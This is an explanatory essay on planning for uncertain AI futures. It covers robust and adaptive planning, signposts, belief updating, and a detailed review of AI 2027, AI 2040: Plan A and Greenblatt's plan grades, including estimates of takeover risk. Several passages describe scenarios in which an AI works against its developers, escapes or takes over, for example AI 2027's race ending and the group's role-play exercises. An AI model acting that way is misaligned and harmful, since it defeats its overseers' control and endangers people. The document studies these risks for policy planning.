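| Governments willing, AI soon | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Governments unwilling, AI late | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Governments unwilling, AI soon | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

She then checks which futures each option fails in. A fails in three and B in two. C fails only if governments are willing but powerful AI arrives before anyone finishes drafting a treaty.

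She could fix this failure by having some of C's staff prepare a short emergency agreement that governments could sign within weeks. This would take time from their other work, so C would do slightly worse in the other three futures, but it would then meet the standard in all four.

She needs probabilities only at this point, to decide whether the amendment is worth making. If there is a 20% chance that governments are willing, and the timing of AI doesn't depend on whether they are, the amendment raises C's expected value only if powerful AI is more than 45% likely to arrive soon. If she thinks it is less likely, she can still make the amendment as a kind of insurance.

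The last step is to choose signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that trigger a change of plan. This is the main concern of adaptive planning. One version, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013, maps out a series of measures and the conditions under which each will stop working. Suppose a dyke protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a storm barrier takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year, the town must start building the barrier by the time the rise reaches 30 centimetres, because the dyke will fail 20 years later.

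### What recent work recommends for AI

Mengesha and colleagues think governments rely too much on ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The UK's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from AI.

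They instead ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. Within each kind, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rate how useful each government capability would be in each scenario.

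Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried. If that result holds up, a government could start building these capabilities before it decides how cautious to be. But this was a small pilot. The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and doesn't put much weight on the ranking.

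Sarma and colleagues reach a similar list by judgement. They think governments should build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these with policies that make sense on only one timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if powerful AI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

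*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios for testing policies. They differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls. In one ending, a "bright winter", cheap open models spread and people have time to adapt. In the other, a breakthrough ends the stall, someone removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

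Better cyber defences would help in both endings. A ban on publishing the most powerful models would do little good in the bright winter and might take away useful tools. In the other ending, governments pass such a ban only after the damage, when nobody can take back the published models. So a planner can invest in cyber defences straight away, but the ban needs a signpost that comes well before the attacks.

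"Plateau" also shows how a scenario can deserve less weight over time. In it, AI progress flattens and investment dries up by late 2026, but by October 2026 neither had happened. The scenario could still happen later, but a planner who gave it a third of her effort in 2025 should probably give it less now.

These sources broadly agree that expertise, testing, monitoring, cyber defence and the ability to coordinate would help in most futures. Their agreement is only moderate evidence, because each list comes from a small team's judgement and nobody has tried these measures in a major AI crisis. Language models also drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' text, under human direction and review.

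### Plans graded by political will

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divided the future in another way in 2025. His plans depend on how hard governments and companies are willing to try to prevent AI systems from taking over:

- **Plan A:** governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development.
- **Plan B:** there is no such agreement, but the US government makes it a priority to give American companies more time, and they can use some of it for safety.
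- **Plan C:** governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend much of its lead over its rivals on safety.
- **Plan D:** the leading company does little by default, and perhaps ten people inside it try to get safety measures adopted.

Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%. With the revised figure, a campaign that shifts 1 percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 0.26 percentage points. The campaign could also help if it only moved the world from Plan D to Plan C.

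That calculation assumes that political will causes the difference in risk. Governments might reach a strong agreement mainly in worlds where the danger is obvious, and those worlds could be safer or more dangerous for other reasons. Grading scenarios by political will also makes it easy to plan for one level and forget that campaigning might raise it.

The grades are still useful for deciding what to prepare. A cheap safety measure that ten employees could persuade their company to adopt would help under Plan D, and would probably still help under the others. A method for inspecting foreign data centres is worth most under Plan A, but it may take years to develop, so somebody has to start while Plan A still looks unlikely. (*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future of this kind.)

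A plan for one grade can also allow for surprises. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company under Plan C. The plan, which its authors call a very rough draft, includes notes on which decisions should change if events differ from what they expect.

### Objections to robust plans

A plan that does reasonably well in every future may not do very well in any of them. The forecaster's table required more than 1 point in every future. If she had required at least 1 point, B would have passed without amendment, and she might have stopped there. She would then have scored 4.5 points less than with the amended C in the future where governments are willing and AI arrives late.

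The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues shows the same problem. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis by themselves, without too much harm to others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability they rated. Governments need coordination in many crises, but it rarely ends one on its own. A government that funded only the most widely useful capabilities could be well organised but unable to shut down a dangerous AI system.

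A broad but thin set of capabilities can also fail because a single one is missing. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the rest useless.

Leaving out probabilities can also make a planner's ranking of measures depend on which scenarios she listed. If she ranks measures by the share of scenarios in which they help, she treats every scenario as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism. Choosing scenarios that differ along dimensions fixed in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues do, makes this kind of bias easier to see but doesn't remove it.

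Robustness can also become an excuse for unlimited caution. Sarma and colleagues point out that people can defend almost any safety spending by mentioning a possible catastrophe, while the research it prevents is easy to overlook because nobody can count it. They also admit that if powerful AI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready.

These objections seem to call for a mixture. The forecaster can use part of her budget to make sure she has some way to act in every important future, and concentrate the rest where it could make a large difference.

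### Signposts and reversible choices

A signpost is most useful if the planner writes down the event, a date, what she will do and who will check. A signpost like "if the political mood improves" is too vague. Sarma and colleagues suggest events such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event should make people revise plans that assume powerful AI is far off.

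However, they warn against committing to an automatic response to such events. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when an AI system crosses one.

Many AI companies have nevertheless adopted "if-then commitments", in which a dangerous capability triggers a safety measure. Mengesha and colleagues see some value in these but note that thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a system has crossed one. Without enforcement, companies tend to give in to commercial pressure. For a government, a signpost that requires a review by a fixed date may be more realistic than one that requires a particular action. The forecaster runs only her own programme,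 so she can commit more firmly.

She might choose as her signpost an announcement by the main governments, before the end of 2028, that they will hold formal talks on slowing AI development. Say she thinks this has a 60% chance if they are willing to cooperate and a 15% chance if they aren't. With a 20% credence that they are willing, the overall chance of an announcement is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%. She can work out in advance what she should believe and do in each case:

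| What happens by the end of 2028 | Chance | Her new credence | Share of effort for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments announce talks | 24% | 50% | 96% |
| They don't | 76% | 10.5% | 26% |

The table shows that a lack of news is also evidence. People who want a plan to succeed tend to specify what good news would make them expand it, but forget to decide how long they will wait for that news.

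The signpost is useful only if she can still move her effort when it appears. She adds 2.56 points on average if she has to keep her original 61% split, and would add about 2.80 if she could move everything after learning the answer, assuming the answer comes before she has done most of the work. Because results rise only with the square root of effort, it would be worth giving up to 16% of her budget for this flexibility, for example by renting an office instead of buying one or hiring people who can do both kinds of work.

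Some choices are much harder to reverse than closing an office. She can't withdraw a dangerous technical result once she has published it, and if she ties her cause to one political party, the other may distrust it for years. An irreversible step needs a larger expected benefit than a reversible one, because she also gives up the chance to act on what she learns later. But some opportunities disappear if she waits, and governments may not take a programme seriously if it looks ready to leave.

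### Predictable changes of mind

According to the table, there is a 76% chance that her credence in cooperation will fall, but this is not a reason to lower it now. The fall would be smaller than the less likely rise, so the two balance. The average of her two possible future credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5% = 20%, which is her current credence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this principle to limit how much people should expect their beliefs to change. A person should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If the forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that her 20% would become 40%, her expected future credence would be at least 0.6 × 40% = 24%, even if it fell to zero in every other case. Her current credence should therefore already be at least 24%.

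Carlsmith worries that many people will break this rule when they think about AI. They give a low chance of catastrophe now, fully expect AI to become far more capable, and will be much more worried when it does. For example, someone may think there is an 80% chance that a future system will be alarmingly capable. If she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a system, and at 10% otherwise, her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today because the danger still feels remote, she is ignoring evidence she already expects to see.

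He made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. That works out to only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived. He realised that he would be more worried than an 8% chance would justify if the AI actually existed, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

A person can still reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, she will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. She expects to see no sign, and if she sees none, her estimate will rise to 10%. But if it jumps to 50%, either she has learned something surprising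 about the waterfall or she didn't really believe her earlier figures.

The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should think there is at most a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%. Few people can honestly be so sure that nothing they learn in the next 20 years will lower their confidence that far.

The rule applies to changes that come from evidence, but people's estimates also change with their moods. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today for that reason. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

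He also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. If the forecaster decides in 2028 that her original 20% was far too low, she should say so and use the better figure, even if her earlier beliefs implied that such a large change was very unlikely.

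## A real case: forecasters who recommend a future they do not predict

The forecaster and her table are invented, but a real group of forecasters has published a plan much like her option A. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, released *AI 2027*, a story that follows AI development month by month until superintelligence arrives. Millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance, and most remember it for its bad ending. In July 2026 the group released a second story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which ends well. The group announced it as a recommendation and not a prediction, but one "plausible enough to aim for".

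AI 2027 was a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare that at each step the writers chose the continuation they thought most likely. A story written this way can still be very unlikely as a whole, since every step has to come true. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

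The story has two endings, neither of which the writers recommended. In the "race" ending, a Chinese rival is close behind, so the leading American company presses on despite signs that its newest AI is working against it. AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using that AI, brings in outside experts and builds a safer one within months. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

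### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040* begins in a world that will build superintelligence by about 2030 if nothing changes. AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes that the United States and China slow down together. China accepts, and the two countries declare where their AI chips are, inspect each other's data centres, and pause all new training while they install monitoring devices. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power, and most other countries have joined.

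Development restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- Governments slow AI progress whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies publish almost all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that no single group controls the best AI.
- Governments can undo much of the progress if the agreement breaks down.

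AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and governments pause AI development at that level while researchers work on alignment. A careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise because the authors decided it would be, but its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to. China therefore needs its own motives for agreeing. It shares some of America's worries about AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

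The rule is a good example of accepting a premise without believing it. The authors can ask what would happen if the United States chose well, and readers can check the answer without agreeing that it will choose well. Because the story assumes good choices, it can't be evidence that the United States will make them.

The stipulation also covers future American governments. The story treats "America" as a single wise actor, but the agreement has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each had an 80% chance of producing a president who kept to it, the chance of getting past both would be 64%. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with both countries wanting a deal like Plan A. In one of them, a new administration abandoned the restrictions, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it.

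Readers also find it hard to tell which parts are recommendations. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo admits that the authors could have made this clearer. The main policies are recommendations, and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow from them. For example, in the story the United States pays its citizens a dividend from the wealth AI creates and pays foreigners much less. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid, but the gap between what citizens and foreigners receive is their guess about what Americans would accept.

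### Why they published it

One reason was to test their own ideas. Kokotajlo thinks many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable when someone spells them out in detail, so he wants anyone with a plan to write a story in which it succeeds. He asks the same of people without a plan, since "we'll muddle through" is also a claim about how events will go. Writing such a story can reveal a missing step, but it can also make an unlikely plan seem more likely, because people find detailed stories persuasive.

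Alexander best remembers another justification, that Plan A should serve as a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. This comparison could be useful even if nobody adopts the plan. But nobody can simply choose Plan A, because it needs China's consent. A modest law with a good chance of passing might do more for safety than a much better treaty with a small chance of being adopted, even though the law would look worse in the comparison.

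Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that it favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. Kokotajlo gives two examples of how quickly governments can change. The Trump administration opposed almost any regulation of AI, then ordered a halt to deployment of one of Anthropic's models over security concerns. An alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union seemed impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

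The group's own exercises show a difficulty with this argument. The group has run about 100 of them, most starting a few months before AI companies automate their research. The United States and China quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually only after an AI has escaped, when it is too late. So the plan works only if a crisis is bad enough to change leaders' minds and early enough to leave them time to act. The exercises are weak evidence about real governments, since the players are volunteers pretending to run countries. Still, they suggest that someone relying on a crisis should prepare measures that governments could take within weeks, like the emergency agreement in the forecaster's amended option C.

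### The odds the authors give

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports more detailed figures from a supplement by Lifland. The ranges in the first column of figures cover five of the six authors. The other two columns give Lifland's own estimates of what would follow if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029.

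| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified agreement to slow down | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
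| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The 3–15% range is lower than the one 80,000 Hours gives, perhaps because "something like it" includes other agreements. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. (Greenblatt (2025), one of the six, used similar lettering to grade plans by political will, but his Plan B doesn't involve sabotage.)

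The table shows how an unlikely scenario can matter more than a likelier one. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D has a 35% chance. Plan A then contributes 4.2 percentage points to the overall chance of a great future (10% of 42%), while Plan D contributes 3.5 (35% of 10%).

Considering only Plan A would also leave out much of the chance of a great future. If B has a 10% chance and C+ and C have 15% each, all within the authors' ranges, the five plans together contribute about 17 percentage points to that chance. Roughly three-quarters of this comes from worlds where Plan A never happens.

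Someone deciding what to work on needs to know how much she could change these odds. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.32 percentage points to the chance of a great future. Moving it from D to C+ adds 0.15. So a campaign for domestic regulation does more good than a campaign for the treaty if it moves a little over twice as much probability. That seems quite possible, since a domestic law doesn't need China's consent. Both figures assume that the plans cause the differences in outcome.

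### What has to go right

For Plan A to succeed, at least six things have to happen:

- The United States decides to slow down in time, and later presidents stick to the decision.
- China agrees.
- Each country finds nearly all of the other's AI chips.
- Companies publish almost all their research.
- Regulators recognise dangerous AI systems and refuse to allow them.
- Researchers solve alignment before the agreement breaks down.

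Kokotajlo thinks publishing research is probably the least likely of the main policies. If countries do adopt the plan, he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, especially in the early years when they are still learning. If the 3–15% range covers the first four conditions and Lifland's 42% covers the rest, the chance of a great future by this route is between about 1% and 6%. Multiplying six separate guesses would be a mistake, since a government that wants an agreement badly enough to propose one will probably also pay for inspections.

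The agreement with China fails the test for a necessary condition, because Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a race. Solving alignment isn't necessary either, because people could decide never to build superintelligence. Every good outcome does require that nobody builds an AI that takes over before people know how to prevent it. Plan A is one way to achieve that, and the authors never claim that it is the only one.

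### If the agreement never comes, or collapses

Much of the early work would still be useful without an agreement, including for domestic regulation. As early steps, the forecasters want governments to hire people who understand AI, track where chips are, protect whistleblowers and make companies explain how they train their models. Kokotajlo would add a rule that companies use at most 20% of their computing power for research and training, compared with roughly half now. He guesses this would slow progress by 25–50%.

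The value of devices for checking another country's data centres depends more on whether there is an agreement. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and building the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Without an agreement, much of that money would be wasted. But if countries did agree and had no devices, they would have to switch their chips off and send people to check, which would be possible but very expensive.

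A collapse is more dangerous, because the world would have built many more data centres while the agreement lasted. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might need only a month if the agreement fails in 2033. The authors propose making the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code.

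Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubts that countries would carry out this threat. If the United States destroyed China's data centres, China would destroy America's, and by then both economies would depend on their data centres. China might therefore break the agreement and bet that the United States wouldn't respond. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen if the danger looked moderate, but thinks a country that was frightened enough would still carry out the threat.

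Kokotajlo also argues that the agreement becomes more stable over time, because each year both sides have more to lose if it fails. This is in tension with his answer to Davidson, because growing potential economic losses give each country a reason to stay in the agreement but also make it less willing to punish the other for leaving.

Davidson would instead limit the construction of data centres and let companies keep improving their software, so that a new race couldn't start with a huge stock of unused computing power. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and researchers may need the extra computing power to make AI safe.

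Kokotajlo thinks that if the agreement collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if there had never been one, since researchers would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. But suppose he is wrong and a collapse always led to an AI takeover, while a lasting agreement gave an 85% chance of avoiding one. Plan A would still beat a race if the agreement had at least a 29% chance of lasting. It would need a 53% chance to beat domestic regulation, which Lifland gives a 45% chance of avoiding a takeover. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that Plan A is better than racing, but much harder to show that it is better than domestic regulation.

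### Criticisms and replies

Many readers think the plan is too hopeful. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists "Never gonna happen" among the objections and answers, "Not with that attitude." He adds that anyone who is sure it won't happen should start looking for an alternative. The joke has some truth in it, because governments are less likely to try something that everyone calls impossible, but a better attitude among commentators won't do much to persuade the Chinese government. Kokotajlo answers the objection more directly, conceding that the agreement is unlikely but arguing that it is still likely enough to take seriously.

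Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a more specific criticism, which Kokotajlo describes as being that the plan accepts too readily that America can't regulate AI until China does. Many Americans already want regulation whatever China does, so the plan relies on an unlikely treaty and neglects American regulation, which is more likely. Kokotajlo largely agrees and wishes the story had started there. He thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if America had already slowed its own companies. Slowing them would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy much of what American ones do.

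The story's timing is another reason to start at home. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI companies will fully automate their research by the end of 2028, but the agreement in the story comes in 2029. So by his estimate, the agreement is about as likely as not to come after the dangerous period has begun.

The economic predictions have also drawn criticism. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts an economy could realistically grow by 50% in one year, as America's does in the story. The authors are unsure of their exact figures too. The criticism matters because Alexander's case for the plan relies on AI creating enough wealth to satisfy everyone, including people who want faster progress. If growth were lower, governments would have less to share and more reason to leave the plan.

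Other critics think the plan would hold AI back too much. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten ask what happens if AI is a more ordinary technology. Alexander wrote that none of this would matter much if the 2040s brought only some clever inventions. A reader replies that slowing AI down would then delay those inventions for no reason and leave people with less help against other problems. This is a fair objection, though the harm from delay depends on how easily governments could lift the restrictions once they saw that progress was slow. The forecasters say they would recommend moving faster or slower if the evidence changed.

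Some people want to stop frontier AI development indefinitely. The authors call this Plan S and think it might even be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so and to produce less progress on alignment. Alexander points to the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. But Plan A has to last about 11 years to reach its end, so the authors need to explain why it would last longer than a shutdown. Part of their answer is that countries would keep getting richer from AI under Plan A.

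A related criticism is that publishing AI research could help someone discover how to build superintelligence with very little computing power, which would make monitoring large data centres useless. Secrecy would make that discovery less likely to spread. But it would also make it harder for outside scientists to notice a company doing something dangerous, and the authors think this second effect matters more.

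Some readers can't tell who the document is for. It runs to 90 pages and ends with far-future speculation that few politicians would want to defend. Kokotajlo partly regrets including that ending, though he also thinks people need to consider where superintelligence might lead. In September the group published a one-page summary for policymakers, and on 30 September he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for more transparency from AI companies and for less computing power to be used to automate AI research, neither of which requires an agreement with China.

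### What has happened since July 2026

Some events since publication have made an agreement look more plausible. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The companies' support makes it easier for a president to propose restrictions but doesn't give China a reason to accept them.

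In July Kokotajlo guessed that China's leaders didn't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believed time was on their side. He expected them to want an agreement only if they became frightened of AI or realised they weren't going to catch up. He leaned towards thinking the United States would be more reluctant than China, because it is ahead.

In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported. This is the most relevant event so far, but governments also hold talks when they don't intend to limit anything. The forecaster's signpost was an announcement of formal talks on slowing AI development, so a general dialogue doesn't meet it.

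She should still treat it as some evidence. Suppose she thinks such a dialogue was 60% likely if the governments are willing to cooperate on slowing AI and 45% likely if they aren't. Her credence that they are willing then rises from 20% to 25%, and option C is still the best choice. A commitment to let foreign inspectors into data centres would be much stronger evidence, because unwilling governments would rarely make one.

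### What different good scenarios tell people to do

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a very different kind of good future in *Success without dignity*, whose title answers Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". Karnofsky thinks humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Fairly basic precautions might be enough to make the first roughly human-level AI systems safe to use, and those systems could then help with the harder problems. This future doesn't require especially wise governments, but it does depend on luck about how difficult alignment is.

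He doesn't conclude that people can relax. If the outcome could go either way, a little more effort may change the odds a lot, as it does in the middle of the log odds curve. His story is a reason to improve ordinary safety measures, such as better tests for deception, tighter security and more accurate feedback during training. Companies might adopt these measures without political change, even while racing, but the measures may achieve little if alignment is very hard.

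The slowdown ending of AI 2027 falls between Karnofsky's story and Plan A. One objection is that it relies on miracles, because experts have to solve in months a problem that had defeated everyone, the company has to keep its lead, and the committee has to use its power decently. *AI 2040* now treats that ending as roughly where Plan C leads, but its authors disagree about how lucky it would be. Two of them, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at about 70%, two at about half, one at a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. On those figures, survival wouldn't be a miracle, but a great future would take more luck, since Lifland gives it only a 20% chance.

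Someone who aims for that ending should prepare for a short period when a few people make the important decisions. Researchers could develop safety methods that a company can apply within months, and employees could agree in advance what evidence would justify stopping. Lawyers could work out rules to prevent a small committee from keeping its power. Most of this work would be wasted if the leading company never paused.

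Plan A gives other people tasks to work on. Engineers could build monitoring devices, officials could learn where the chips are, and diplomats could find out what China would accept.

The authors' odds don't imply that everyone should do this work. If the forecaster used their 3–15% as her credence that governments will cooperate, option B or C would come out best in her running table, depending on the exact figure. Even the top of the 5–20% range is too low for option A. But her table describes whole programmes, and very few people are working on how to verify an agreement. A hardware engineer who gives an agreement only a 5% chance could still do more good by building monitoring devices than by becoming one more person testing AI models.
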